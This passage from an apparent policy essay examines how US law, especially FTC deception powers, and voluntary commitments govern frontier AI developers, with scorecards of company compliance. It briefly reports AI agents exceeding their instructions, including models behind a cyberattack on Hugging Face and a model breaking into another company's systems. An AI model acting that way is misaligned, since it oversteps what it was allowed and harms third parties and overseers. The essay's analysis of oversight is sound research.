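Section 5 of the Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. It doesn't require a company to make any promise about safety, but if the company makes one and breaks it, the FTC may be able to treat the promise as a false statement to customers. Under the agency's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, it must prove three things:

- The company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers.
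- Consumers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances would have taken it that way.
- The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers bought or did.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that it actually misled a particular customer.

Suppose a developer's website says, "We test every model for hacking ability before release and publish the results." If the developer releases an untested model while that sentence is still on the site, the FTC has a fairly simple case that the statement is false. If the website says only, "We are committed to developing AI responsibly," it's hard to name a fact that would prove the sentence false. Courts often treat such general praise as puffery, which they don't expect reasonable consumers to rely on.

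Many commitments fall between these two. A company may say that it "intends" to test its models, or will do so "where appropriate". It may also reserve the right to change its policy, and announce the change before it departs from the old version. A promise about the future can still be deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, or continues to advertise it after abandoning the practice. But the agency usually needs internal documents to prove this.

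Materiality can also be hard to establish. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but a developer could reply that nobody chooses a chatbot because of how the company tests it for knowledge of biological weapons. Mufarrige (2026), in *Remarks for Venable Ad Law Symposium*, an FTC speech on advertising, observed that people don't need to know how an engine works to drive a car, and a developer might argue the same about technical safety tests. That argument would be less convincing to a business that had given an AI agent access to its computer systems because the developer promised strong safeguards.

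Deception law also does little for people who never saw the promise. If a model attacks a water utility that isn't a customer, the developer did not mislead the utility into buying anything. The FTC might instead call the developer's conduct unfair, which doesn't require a promise. It would have to show that the developer's weak safeguards caused or were likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition didn't outweigh it.

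Even in a successful case, the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises. Those promises did acquire real force, but only seven years later, in 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for allegedly violating the order. Private citizens can't sue under the Act, so the public depends on the FTC's willingness to act or on state consumer protection laws.

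All this gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that commits to a specific test takes on legal risk that a rival making only vague promises almost entirely avoids. Precise standards such as those Mueller and Yoo favour would help only if companies had some reason to adopt them publicly.

### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

The FTC is now using these powers to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. It confirmed the investigation on September 30, 2026, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The New York Post, which broke the story, reported that the inquiry had been under way for months. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the news came a day after technology leaders signed a White House accord that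 the President described as "morally" binding. A senior FTC official told ABC that the agency was looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts.

The FTC inquiry followed several cases in which AI agents went beyond their instructions. OpenAI had disclosed in July that two of its models were responsible for a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, distinguishes the inquiry from an earlier FTC study about competition, begun in 2024, which looked at partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies.

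By mid-October the FTC had sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency confirmed this, and that a source told Axios the subpoenas sought documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and content about privacy policies. The source also said the FTC planned to seek testimony from top executives and to send demands to other AI companies later. At the start of October the agency had not said whether it had found any violations, and a subpoena, as a demand for evidence, does not establish that a company broke the law.

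The list of documents suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew, which is how it would build a deception case. Journalists and outside auditors usually can't make that comparison. The public may not learn much for a while, because the law generally keeps documents obtained this way confidential during an investigation. If the FTC files a complaint or announces a settlement, it will normally have to explain what it thinks the company did wrong, but it could also close the case without publicity.

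State attorneys general can also take companies to court. The day before Engadget's report, eight of them sued OpenAI, alleging that it had violated consumer protection laws. With several enforcers, a broken promise is less likely to go unpunished because one agency is reluctant to act, although companies could also face conflicting demands.

The FTC's recent record also gives some reason to question Wu's faith that agencies will represent the public. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The New Jawboning* (2026) argues that the Trump administration has used the FTC and FCC to put political pressure on speech. Its examples include FTC warning letters to Apple and major credit-card networks. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as aimed more at American industry leadership than at regulation. None of this shows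 that the AI inquiry is improper. But an agency could use the same subpoenas to protect consumers or to punish a company that had annoyed the White House, and outsiders would struggle to tell which until the agency made its case in public.

### Whether frontier AI meets Wu's conditions

Frontier AI in late 2026 meets Wu's condition of rapid change. Ball noted in 2025 that developers were already updating their models almost weekly, and the incidents of 2026 showed regulators new kinds of failure. A detailed rule about dangerous capabilities could be out of date before it took effect.

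But regulators are much more uncertain about some questions than others. They may not know which test score should block a release, but they know enough to require a developer to report that its model broke into another company's systems, and to require officials to record why they asked for a delay. Wu's argument gives little reason to leave such duties to informal threats and requests.

His claim that an agency can easily correct a mistaken threat also applies only partly. If officials wrongly delay a model for a month, they can then let the developer release it, although the developer may have lost customers. But if they wrongly accept a promise and the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can take them back. Ball points out that anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards, often with little computing power. This strengthens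 the case for acting fast but weakens the case for relying on measures a company can refuse.

Another problem is that an agency may lack the legal authority to carry out its threat. If Frazier is right to doubt that export controls reach AI models, a threat to use them resembles the FCC's action against Madison River. The FTC has clearer authority when it warns a developer about false advertising, because Congress gave it the job of policing such advertising.

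Wu gives no date or test for when an industry becomes settled enough for rules, and Brito objects that nobody can reliably tell. This matters more for AI than it did for bamboo shirts because, if the technology keeps changing at its present speed, officials could cite "high uncertainty" to justify informal pressure for as long as they find it convenient.

How often officials have made a request may be a better guide to when to formalize it than the age of the industry. Once they have asked several developers for much the same thing, they should know enough to put the request in writing and invite comments. The government seems to have reached that point on testing before release, since it already has a written framework, although it has kept the text secret. It could still be too early to fix the technical thresholds in law. For several more generations of models, a threat with a short expiry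 date may work better than a rule on thresholds, provided that officials publish their reasons and have the legal power to carry out the threat.

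## The case that procedure favours the regulated companies

If the government put its testing requests in writing and invited comments, most of the comments would probably come from AI companies and their trade associations. Outcomes like this worry scholars who want strong government and think American administrative law already has too much procedure. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that procedural requirements mostly help those with the most to lose from government action.

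Bagley addresses fellow liberals, who tend to defend procedure as the source of agencies' legitimacy. He points out that Republicans in Congress who want less regulation keep proposing more procedure. One of their bills would have required an oral hearing with cross-examination for every high-impact rule. He reasons that if more procedure helps the opponents of regulation, removing some might help its supporters. Writers such as Ezra Klein and Jen Pahlka have since taken up the argument, according to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank.

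### How each added step helps a rule's opponents

Every required step takes staff time, and most steps need attention from the same few managers, so even a minor step can delay a rule. Delay gives opponents longer to lobby Congress and the White House, and an election may remove the officials who wanted the rule. Some steps also let people outside the agency block a rule. About four dozen people in a White House office review between 415 and 831 significant agency actions a year. They can reject a rule but have little capacity to prompt one. Courts can also block rules, and about one in three challenges to agency action succeeds on some ground. An agency that expects a lawsuit may weaken its rule in advance.

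Lawyers call this stiffening of the process "ossification", a term that E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), applied to rulemaking. McGarity (1992) developed the idea in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Human Cost of Regulatory Ossification*, he later blamed presidents, Congress and the courts for adding analytical requirements to a simple procedure. Judges had also begun to take a "hard look" at the technical basis of each rule. But McGarity doesn't object to notice and comment itself, and in Senate testimony he praised the basic 1946 model for letting affected people take part and making agencies explain themselves.

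His 1992 article also warned that agencies were turning to less participatory methods to get around the process. Kovacs (2018), in *Rules About Rulemaking and the Rise of the Unitary Executive*, argues that courts invented several duties that the Administrative Procedure Act does not contain, including a full rulemaking record and long replies to comments, and that presidents now make decisions themselves because agencies have become too slow. If so, heavy procedure may produce some of the informal governance that Noah and Brito complain about. But heavy procedure probably doesn't explain the White House's request to OpenAI. No agency had a general power to delay a release, so officials had no slow procedure to avoid.

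Bagley's best example is the Clean Water Rule. In April 2014 the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers proposed a rule on which wetlands federal law covers. They received more than a million comments. Many people found the draft vague and asked for fixed distance limits, which the agencies added to the final rule in 2015. Several states then sued, arguing in part that the final rule differed too much from the proposal, although many of them had asked for distance limits. An appeals court blocked the rule nationwide.

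The Trump administration suspended the rule in 2018, and a court threw out the suspension because the agencies had skipped notice and comment. By 2019 roughly half the states were under the new rule and half under older ones. Procedure had delayed the agencies for years, but it had also stopped a new administration from dropping the rule overnight. Bagley accepts that this happens but maintains that, on balance, procedure protects the status quo. Federal law currently imposes few duties on frontier AI developers, so protecting the status quo favours them. If Congress passed a strong statute and an agency wrote rules under it, procedure would start to protect those rules.

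### Who comments, and whose comments count

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined 40 rules at four agencies to test whether business influences rules through public comments. Bagley reports that they found business interests had sent nine times as many comments as public interest groups, and that the business comments were of higher quality. Agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit business commenters, but not anyone else.

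This is good evidence of unequal participation but weaker evidence of undue influence. An agency may change a rule because it fears a lawsuit or because the comment was right. If a developer's engineers show that a proposed test measures the wrong thing, the agency ought to drop the test. The critics can reply that public interest groups would also write better comments if they had the money. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner describes how industry can also overwhelm an agency with technical material. Officials don't know which comment a judge will later consider vital, so they have to answer all the substantive ones, and poorer groups can't keep up.

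The imbalance varies by stage. The first two rows below come from a study by Wagner and two colleagues of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. The third is Bagley's count of challenges to agency rulemaking in two federal courts in Washington in 2015 and 2016. He calls it a rough estimate.

| Stage | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings, letters and calls before the proposal | 170 times as many as public interest groups | |
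| Public comments | 81% of comments | 4% of comments |
| Lawsuits (106 cases) | Brought 66 | Took part in 30 |

Kimberly Krawiec found a pattern in banking similar to the one in the first row. Financial institutions and their representatives accounted for 93% of contacts with federal agencies before the agencies issued the Volcker Rule, a bank regulation that followed the financial crisis.

These figures are awkward for the critics of procedure, because industry's advantage was greatest where there was the least procedure. Comments favoured industry by about 20 to 1, private contacts by 170 to 1 and lawsuits by about 2 to 1. Bagley attributes the private contacts to the courts' requirement that a final rule be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. An agency therefore has to settle most of the content before it publishes anything, and companies lobby it then. That is plausible, but abolishing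 the comment period would hardly help the public if the bargaining then took place in private. Wagner suggests more promising reforms, which Bagley cites, such as paying for public interest groups to take part and limiting how much material anyone can submit.

Bagley makes a similar complaint about the Freedom of Information Act. Companies use it far more than journalists do, often to learn about competitors, and their requests lengthen delays for everyone else. One remedy is for agencies to publish records without waiting for a request. If the law had required publication of the White House's framework on AI models, Protect Democracy would not have needed to sue.

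### Whether procedure really slows rulemaking

The Yackees later also tested the ossification thesis. In a 2012 article, they measured how many regulations federal agencies issued from 1950 to 1990, and how quickly. If ossification were severe, agencies should have issued few rules and taken a long time over them. The Yackees found that agencies issued many rules fairly quickly, and concluded that their results "disconfirm" the thesis.

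Richard Pierce, another administrative law scholar, objected that the thesis is about economically significant rules, whereas the Yackees had mostly counted everyday ones. Bagley adds that an agency under pressure may issue many weak rules in place of a few strict ones. He also thinks that new technology and a more complex world should have increased the number of rules, so a steady count could mean that agencies issued fewer than they otherwise would have.

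Pierce's objection matters for AI because any rule that could delay a frontier model would be economically significant, and companies would contest it. Bagley's last point is harder to use because nobody can observe how many rules agencies would have written under a lighter procedure, so almost any count is consistent with the claim that they would have written more. The Yackees' study also stops in 1990, in the middle of the two decades when McGarity says the process grew rigid. The Yackees have the better evidence on ordinary rules, but the critics are probably right about large, contested ones. Support for the critics' view comes more from cases like the Clean Water Rule than from counts of rules.

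### A rule's timetable against the pace of releases

Suppose an agency with the necessary authority begins drafting a rule on tests for dangerous capabilities. The timetable below allows six months for drafting. After that, the uncontested version uses the maximum review and comment periods that Mark and Scher give. The contested version allows 14 months between the proposal and the final rule, the time the Clean Water Rule took, and a year for a court case after the rule takes effect. Both versions assume that developers together release two models a month, based on Frazier and Rozenshtein's count of six in three months.

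| Step | Uncontested rule | Contested rule | Models released by then, if contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency starts drafting | Month 0 | Month 0 | 0 |
| Draft goes to the White House | Month 6 | Month 6 | 12 |
| Agency publishes the proposal | Month 9 | Month 9 | 18 |
| Agency issues the final rule | Month 14 | Month 23 | 46 |
| Rule takes effect | Month 15 | Month 24 | 48 |
| Court decides the challenge | No challenge | Month 36 | 72 |

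Many of those 72 models would be minor updates or cheaper versions, but the pace is realistic. Google alone released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A benchmark that staff chose in the third month would be badly out of date by the time a judge approved it, whereas a duty to report serious incidents would stay useful for much longer.

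### When large companies ask for rules

The companies described so far have resisted rules and used procedure to weaken them, but some critics worry that leading developers want rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. These critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes its regulation to serve itself. The opinion article *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (Townhall, 2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier.

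A fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). If audits and safety reports cost every developer $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with annual revenue of $50 million would spend 40%.

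The argument came to a head over a plan for federal legislation that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on November 30, 2026 as *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists the main proposals:

- Developers would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
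- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access much like an employee's.
- Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.
- Models would have to meet safety thresholds before a company could advance them further.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports him saying that big labs could absorb the fixed costs, especially with a single family of models, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In August he had compared an AI regulator to the DMV, the American office that issues driving licences, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. In a September reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's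 Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they led the field and needed nobody's permission. He also argued that they already faced heavy liability for a damaging cyberattack, and that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to count as independent.

Sacks's point about fixed costs applies to some parts of the plan more than others. Risk reports and resident evaluators cost roughly the same whatever a company's size. A waiting period most burdens the company with the strongest model, and doesn't burden a business that adapts a small one. In an August post that Kahn describes, Amodei had also said that Anthropic tries to favour proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget.

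Amodei's November essay also partly answers the complaint about liability. Townhall had objected that his September essay didn't mention product liability, which grows with the harm a product does and so would cost Anthropic more than a start-up. In passages quoted by the AI blogger Zvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei now says that following the new rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. Ball's scheme was more generous to developers, because it would have given certified companies that protection.

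Amodei responds to "just slow down" by arguing that only a law can bind every company. Starting in November, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, a delay he called "very substantial" given that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released the last of its four Gemini 4 models that same month. Sacks is right that no law stopped Anthropic from waiting, but Anthropic's decision did not require Google to wait.

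Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, disputes the idea that safety rules must end competition. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although big chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison makes the case for regulation look somewhat stronger than it is, since opening a restaurant doesn't take billions of dollars' worth of chips. It does show that a fixed compliance cost matters less when it is small compared with the cost of entering the market. This is true of frontier models, but much less true of the custom models that Sacks mentions.

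The plan got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, as Terry reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), and some critics thought it too weak. Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Such criticism doesn't disprove capture, since a company could ask for mild rules to head off harsh ones. Bagley warns that people who argue about capture are usually arguing about whose views should count, because nobody can call a company's influence undue without first deciding what the rule ought to have been.

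A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with a few congressional offices, and that leaked in September, is more telling evidence. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the company's head of federal affairs defended the draft but promised to revise that part. By November Amodei was saying that a federal law should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Critics could object to the bill only because somebody had leaked it. Outsiders similarly rarely learn what industry tells an agency before the agency publishes a proposal.

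Avoiding legislation wouldn't prevent capture either. The voluntary White House accord of September 29 calls for four layers of internal controls, which every signatory already had, according to the newsletter AI Central. The accord also states that these measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". If Congress later codifies them, the signatories will have helped write the rules and complied with them in advance, while smaller developers pay to catch up.

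### How formal oversight could move faster

Defenders of formal procedure can give up many of the steps that McGarity and Kovacs criticise and still insist on written reasons and a right of appeal. The simplest answer to the slow timetable is an interim order. The FRONTIER Act, a bill two House members introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The company could then seek review within the agency, but courts would have only a limited role while the order was provisional, as the newsletter writer amuse notes in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Under the slower and safer process in Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would ask a federal court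 to block the model, with an independent evaluator's assessment as evidence.

An emergency power can be abused, as the 90-minute export control letter to Anthropic suggests. It would help if emergency orders lapsed after 30 days unless the agency issued full findings. Officials could still act at once, but they could not delay giving their reasons for long.

Deadlines are the usual answer to Sacks's queue. At two releases a month and 90 days for each review, an agency would have six reviews open at any time. If it had the staff to finish only 18 of the year's 24 reviews, six models would be waiting at the end of the first year, and a newly submitted model would wait about four months before testing began. A deadline caps that wait, but the law still has to specify what happens if the agency misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposal that would let developers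 release a model if the government's testers missed the deadline. Such a requirement would bind developers only to the extent that the agency could keep up with its reviews. If developers instead had to wait until the review was finished, Congress could in effect ban new releases by cutting the agency's budget.

Size thresholds deal with the start-up problem more directly. As amuse describes the FRONTIER Act, only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need continuous assessment by a licensed outside body. The start-up with $50 million in revenue would fall far below the revenue threshold. But few organisations may qualify as assessors, and a shortage could delay releases even without a government queue. For this reason, the bill would have Congress's audit office check the assessor market every year.

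Thresholds can also miss the models that matter. Zvi points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their models based its threshold on each model's past revenue, so every new model would have been exempt at release. Counting the whole company's revenue would fix that, but it would not cover a small developer whose downloadable model turned out to be dangerous, a risk that Ya Libnan says AI safety advocates have long raised. An emergency power that applied to companies of any size would matter more for such a model than a threshold.

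The last option is to let a decision take effect and review it afterwards. The FRONTIER Act's annual audits would work this way for large developers, who could release models between audits. Bagley would apply a similar principle to lawsuits. He questions the presumption that companies may challenge a rule before an agency has enforced it, and the practice of striking down a whole rule over a procedural defect. Under his approach, the rule in the contested timetable would stay in force between months 24 and 36 while the court considered it. A company that eventually won would have borne the cost of an unlawful rule for a year. That cost would be modest for a duty to report incidents but far higher for a 90-day hold on a release.

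## Whether AI developers have kept their voluntary commitments

The FRONTIER Act and Amodei's plan are still proposals, so federal oversight of frontier developers depends largely on the companies' voluntary commitments. The companies made their first joint commitments to the US government in July 2023, so researchers have had time to check whether they kept them.

### The 2023 White House commitments

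Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies.

The commitments were too loosely worded to score directly, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. For example, a promise about research on societal risks became four indicators, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety team. To earn that point, a company had to identify such a team publicly and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

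Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. They attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. If two people with the same rubric disagree on about a quarter of the scores, a company and a regulator would probably struggle to agree on what the company had promised.

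OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with four points (13%). The average score was 53%. The table gives the average for each commitment and a possible interpretation of a missing point.

| Commitment | Average score | What a missing point probably means |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking or labelling AI-made audio and images | 92% | A real gap, since companies that make neither passed automatically |
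| Public reporting on models | 64% | A broken promise, since the promise was to publish |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Unclear, because the wording is so broad |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% | Unclear, because much of this information is confidential |
| Red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its flaws | 35% | Unclear, because a company can test in private |
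| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | Little work, since companies like to publicise it |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | No reward scheme, since a secret one would attract nobody |
| Security of model weights | 23% | Very little, because good security is partly secret |

The paper's summary gives the average score for weight security as 17%. This differs from the average in the detailed results because Palantir scores zero in the summary and 100% in the detailed results. At least ten companies scored zero, whichever Palantir score is correct.

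### Undisclosed work and broken promises

A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish what they did. A company might guard its model weights well and say nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. It might also have given a government information that it is not allowed to release.

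This defence is much weaker for public reporting. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them, but only five reported safety evaluations. Even OpenAI did not earn the point for reporting its model's limitations. These gaps are better evidence of broken promises than the much lower scores on security.

Some scores may be too generous because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something counterproductive. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety groups, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

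The White House did not set up a way to monitor the commitments, so companies largely judged their own compliance. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, which pays people for finding security flaws, but did not specify that it covered AI systems. A year after the first signing, MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done, and six replied. Anthropic later published a page listing the steps it had taken on each commitment, which makes its claims easier to check but does not prove them.

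The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. The scores don't show whether the pledge changed what a company did, because a company that had tested its models for years got the same point as one that started because of the pledge.

### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

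In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and others joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks that explain how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks, and how they will respond if a model becomes too dangerous. This promise is easier to check than most of those from 2023, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework.

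Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that 12 companies had published a frontier safety framework and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung, which had also signed the commitments, appear in neither list. Six of the 18 companies that the researchers could classify had therefore broken their promise to publish a framework, and undisclosed safety work would not have fulfilled it.

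The researchers then scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company defined the most risk it would accept, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33% and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

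These percentages measure how much a company has promised in writing and how precisely, not whether it kept its promises. OpenAI's scores of 83% on the 2023 commitments and 33% on its framework don't conflict, because the 2023 rubric required some evidence of action while the later one used a demanding standard from older industries. A careful company that writes little down can also score too low in the later study. SaferAI staff wrote that study, and SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third.

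xAI is one clear example of a company departing from its framework. It had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. xAI had also removed specific danger thresholds that appeared in its draft framework, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations.

The most recent scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on their safety practices, including their voluntary commitments. Grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- to F, and no company scored above D+ on preparation for existential risks. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the overall grades do not certify how safely any particular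 model performs.

The table compares results for some of the companies. The three columns use different methods and dates, so a fall from left to right does not mean that a company got worse.

| Company | 2023 commitments, evidence to December 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 study | Safety index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
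| Meta | 67% | 21% | Fourth of nine |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | None published | F |

Not answering the institute's survey also affects these grades. Mistral, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer it, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral objected that the method doesn't suit a company whose models anyone can download and modify. That may be a fair complaint about some of the index, but it doesn't explain Mistral's missing framework, since Meta published one while also releasing downloadable models.

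Companies can also change what they promised. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), citing the index, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near certain danger thresholds.

### The September 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four layers of "controls and audits" that the signatories believe each company should adopt:

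1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they don't hack into other systems.
2. **An internal checking team.** This team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This independent body assesses whether the controls work.
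4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories set no deadline for these measures and no penalty for failing to carry them out, and they named no auditor. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that they also did not agree on a single way of testing models. In the accord, the signatories say they hope the measures will give the public confidence, but the auditors report to the board, and no clause requires the company to publish their findings.

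The most detailed criticism of the accord's wording is the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding national security agreements with companies at the US Treasury. By law, those agreements had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord's main sentence begins "we believe each company should implement", and Martin says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could prove a breach. According to Martin, the accord uses "will" only where the companies say they will meet regularly to set standards.

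That reading is a little too harsh, because the accord ends with a firmer sentence. The signatories say that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. Given that sentence, a company that still had no outside auditor after several years would find the failure hard to explain, and the FTC might take an interest. But the accord sets no deadline, so nobody can say when a company is late.

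Martin's other objection is that the accord does nothing to make neglecting safety more expensive. Safety work competes with work on more capable models for staff and computing power, and a company has a business reason to shift resources to safety only if it is as profitable. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, according to a leaked filing that Martin cites.

### How the accord compares with the 2023 commitments

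The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) ran to three pages, while the accord had one page of text and a page of signatures. The White House document went into much more detail about testing and listed dangers that companies should look for, including a model's ability to copy itself or control physical systems.

| Subject | 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
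| Signatories | 16 companies by July 2024 | Six companies and the President |
| Models covered | At first, only models more powerful than any yet released; later, those more powerful than the company's own best | "Frontier models", without a definition |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for a list of risks | Monitoring during training and deployment, with fewer named risks |
| Outside experts | Help to test models before major releases | Assess whether the company's controls work |
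| Sharing information | With other companies and governments | Regular meetings between companies |
| Model weights | Limited access and a programme to detect insider threats | No specific promise |
| Flaws found by outsiders | Bounties, contests or prizes | No specific promise |
| Labelling AI-made content | Watermarks or records of origin for audio and images | No promise |
| Public reporting | Capabilities, limitations, safety evaluations and societal risks | No promise |
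| Societal risks and benefits | Research on bias and privacy, and work on problems such as climate change | No promise |
| Internal oversight | Empowered trust and safety teams | A checking team and an independent board committee |
| Future law | Commitments last until regulation covers the same issues | It "may make sense to codify" the measures |
| Deadlines and penalties | None | None |

The accord is stronger than the 2023 commitments on how a company governs itself. In 2023 the signatories promised nothing about their boards, and outside experts were to look for flaws in models but did not have to check whether the company's own safeguards worked. The promise to stop models from hacking is also new. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out that it followed incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed.

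But the accord leaves out the promise to report publicly, which gave Wang and colleagues their firmest evidence. An outsider scoring the accord in 2028 could look for the names of an auditor and the directors on the committee. They would learn whether the auditor had found anything, or whether the company had fixed it, only if the company chose to disclose it.

Who does the auditing also remains unresolved. In 2023, news reports such as AllSides' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) noted that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold companies accountable. Federal News Network's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules for auditors, so that careless ones can't undercut those who do the work properly. The writer has a business interest in such rules, but Ball's plan for private oversight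 bodies also included safeguards against competition that lowers standards.

### Paris and Dumfries House

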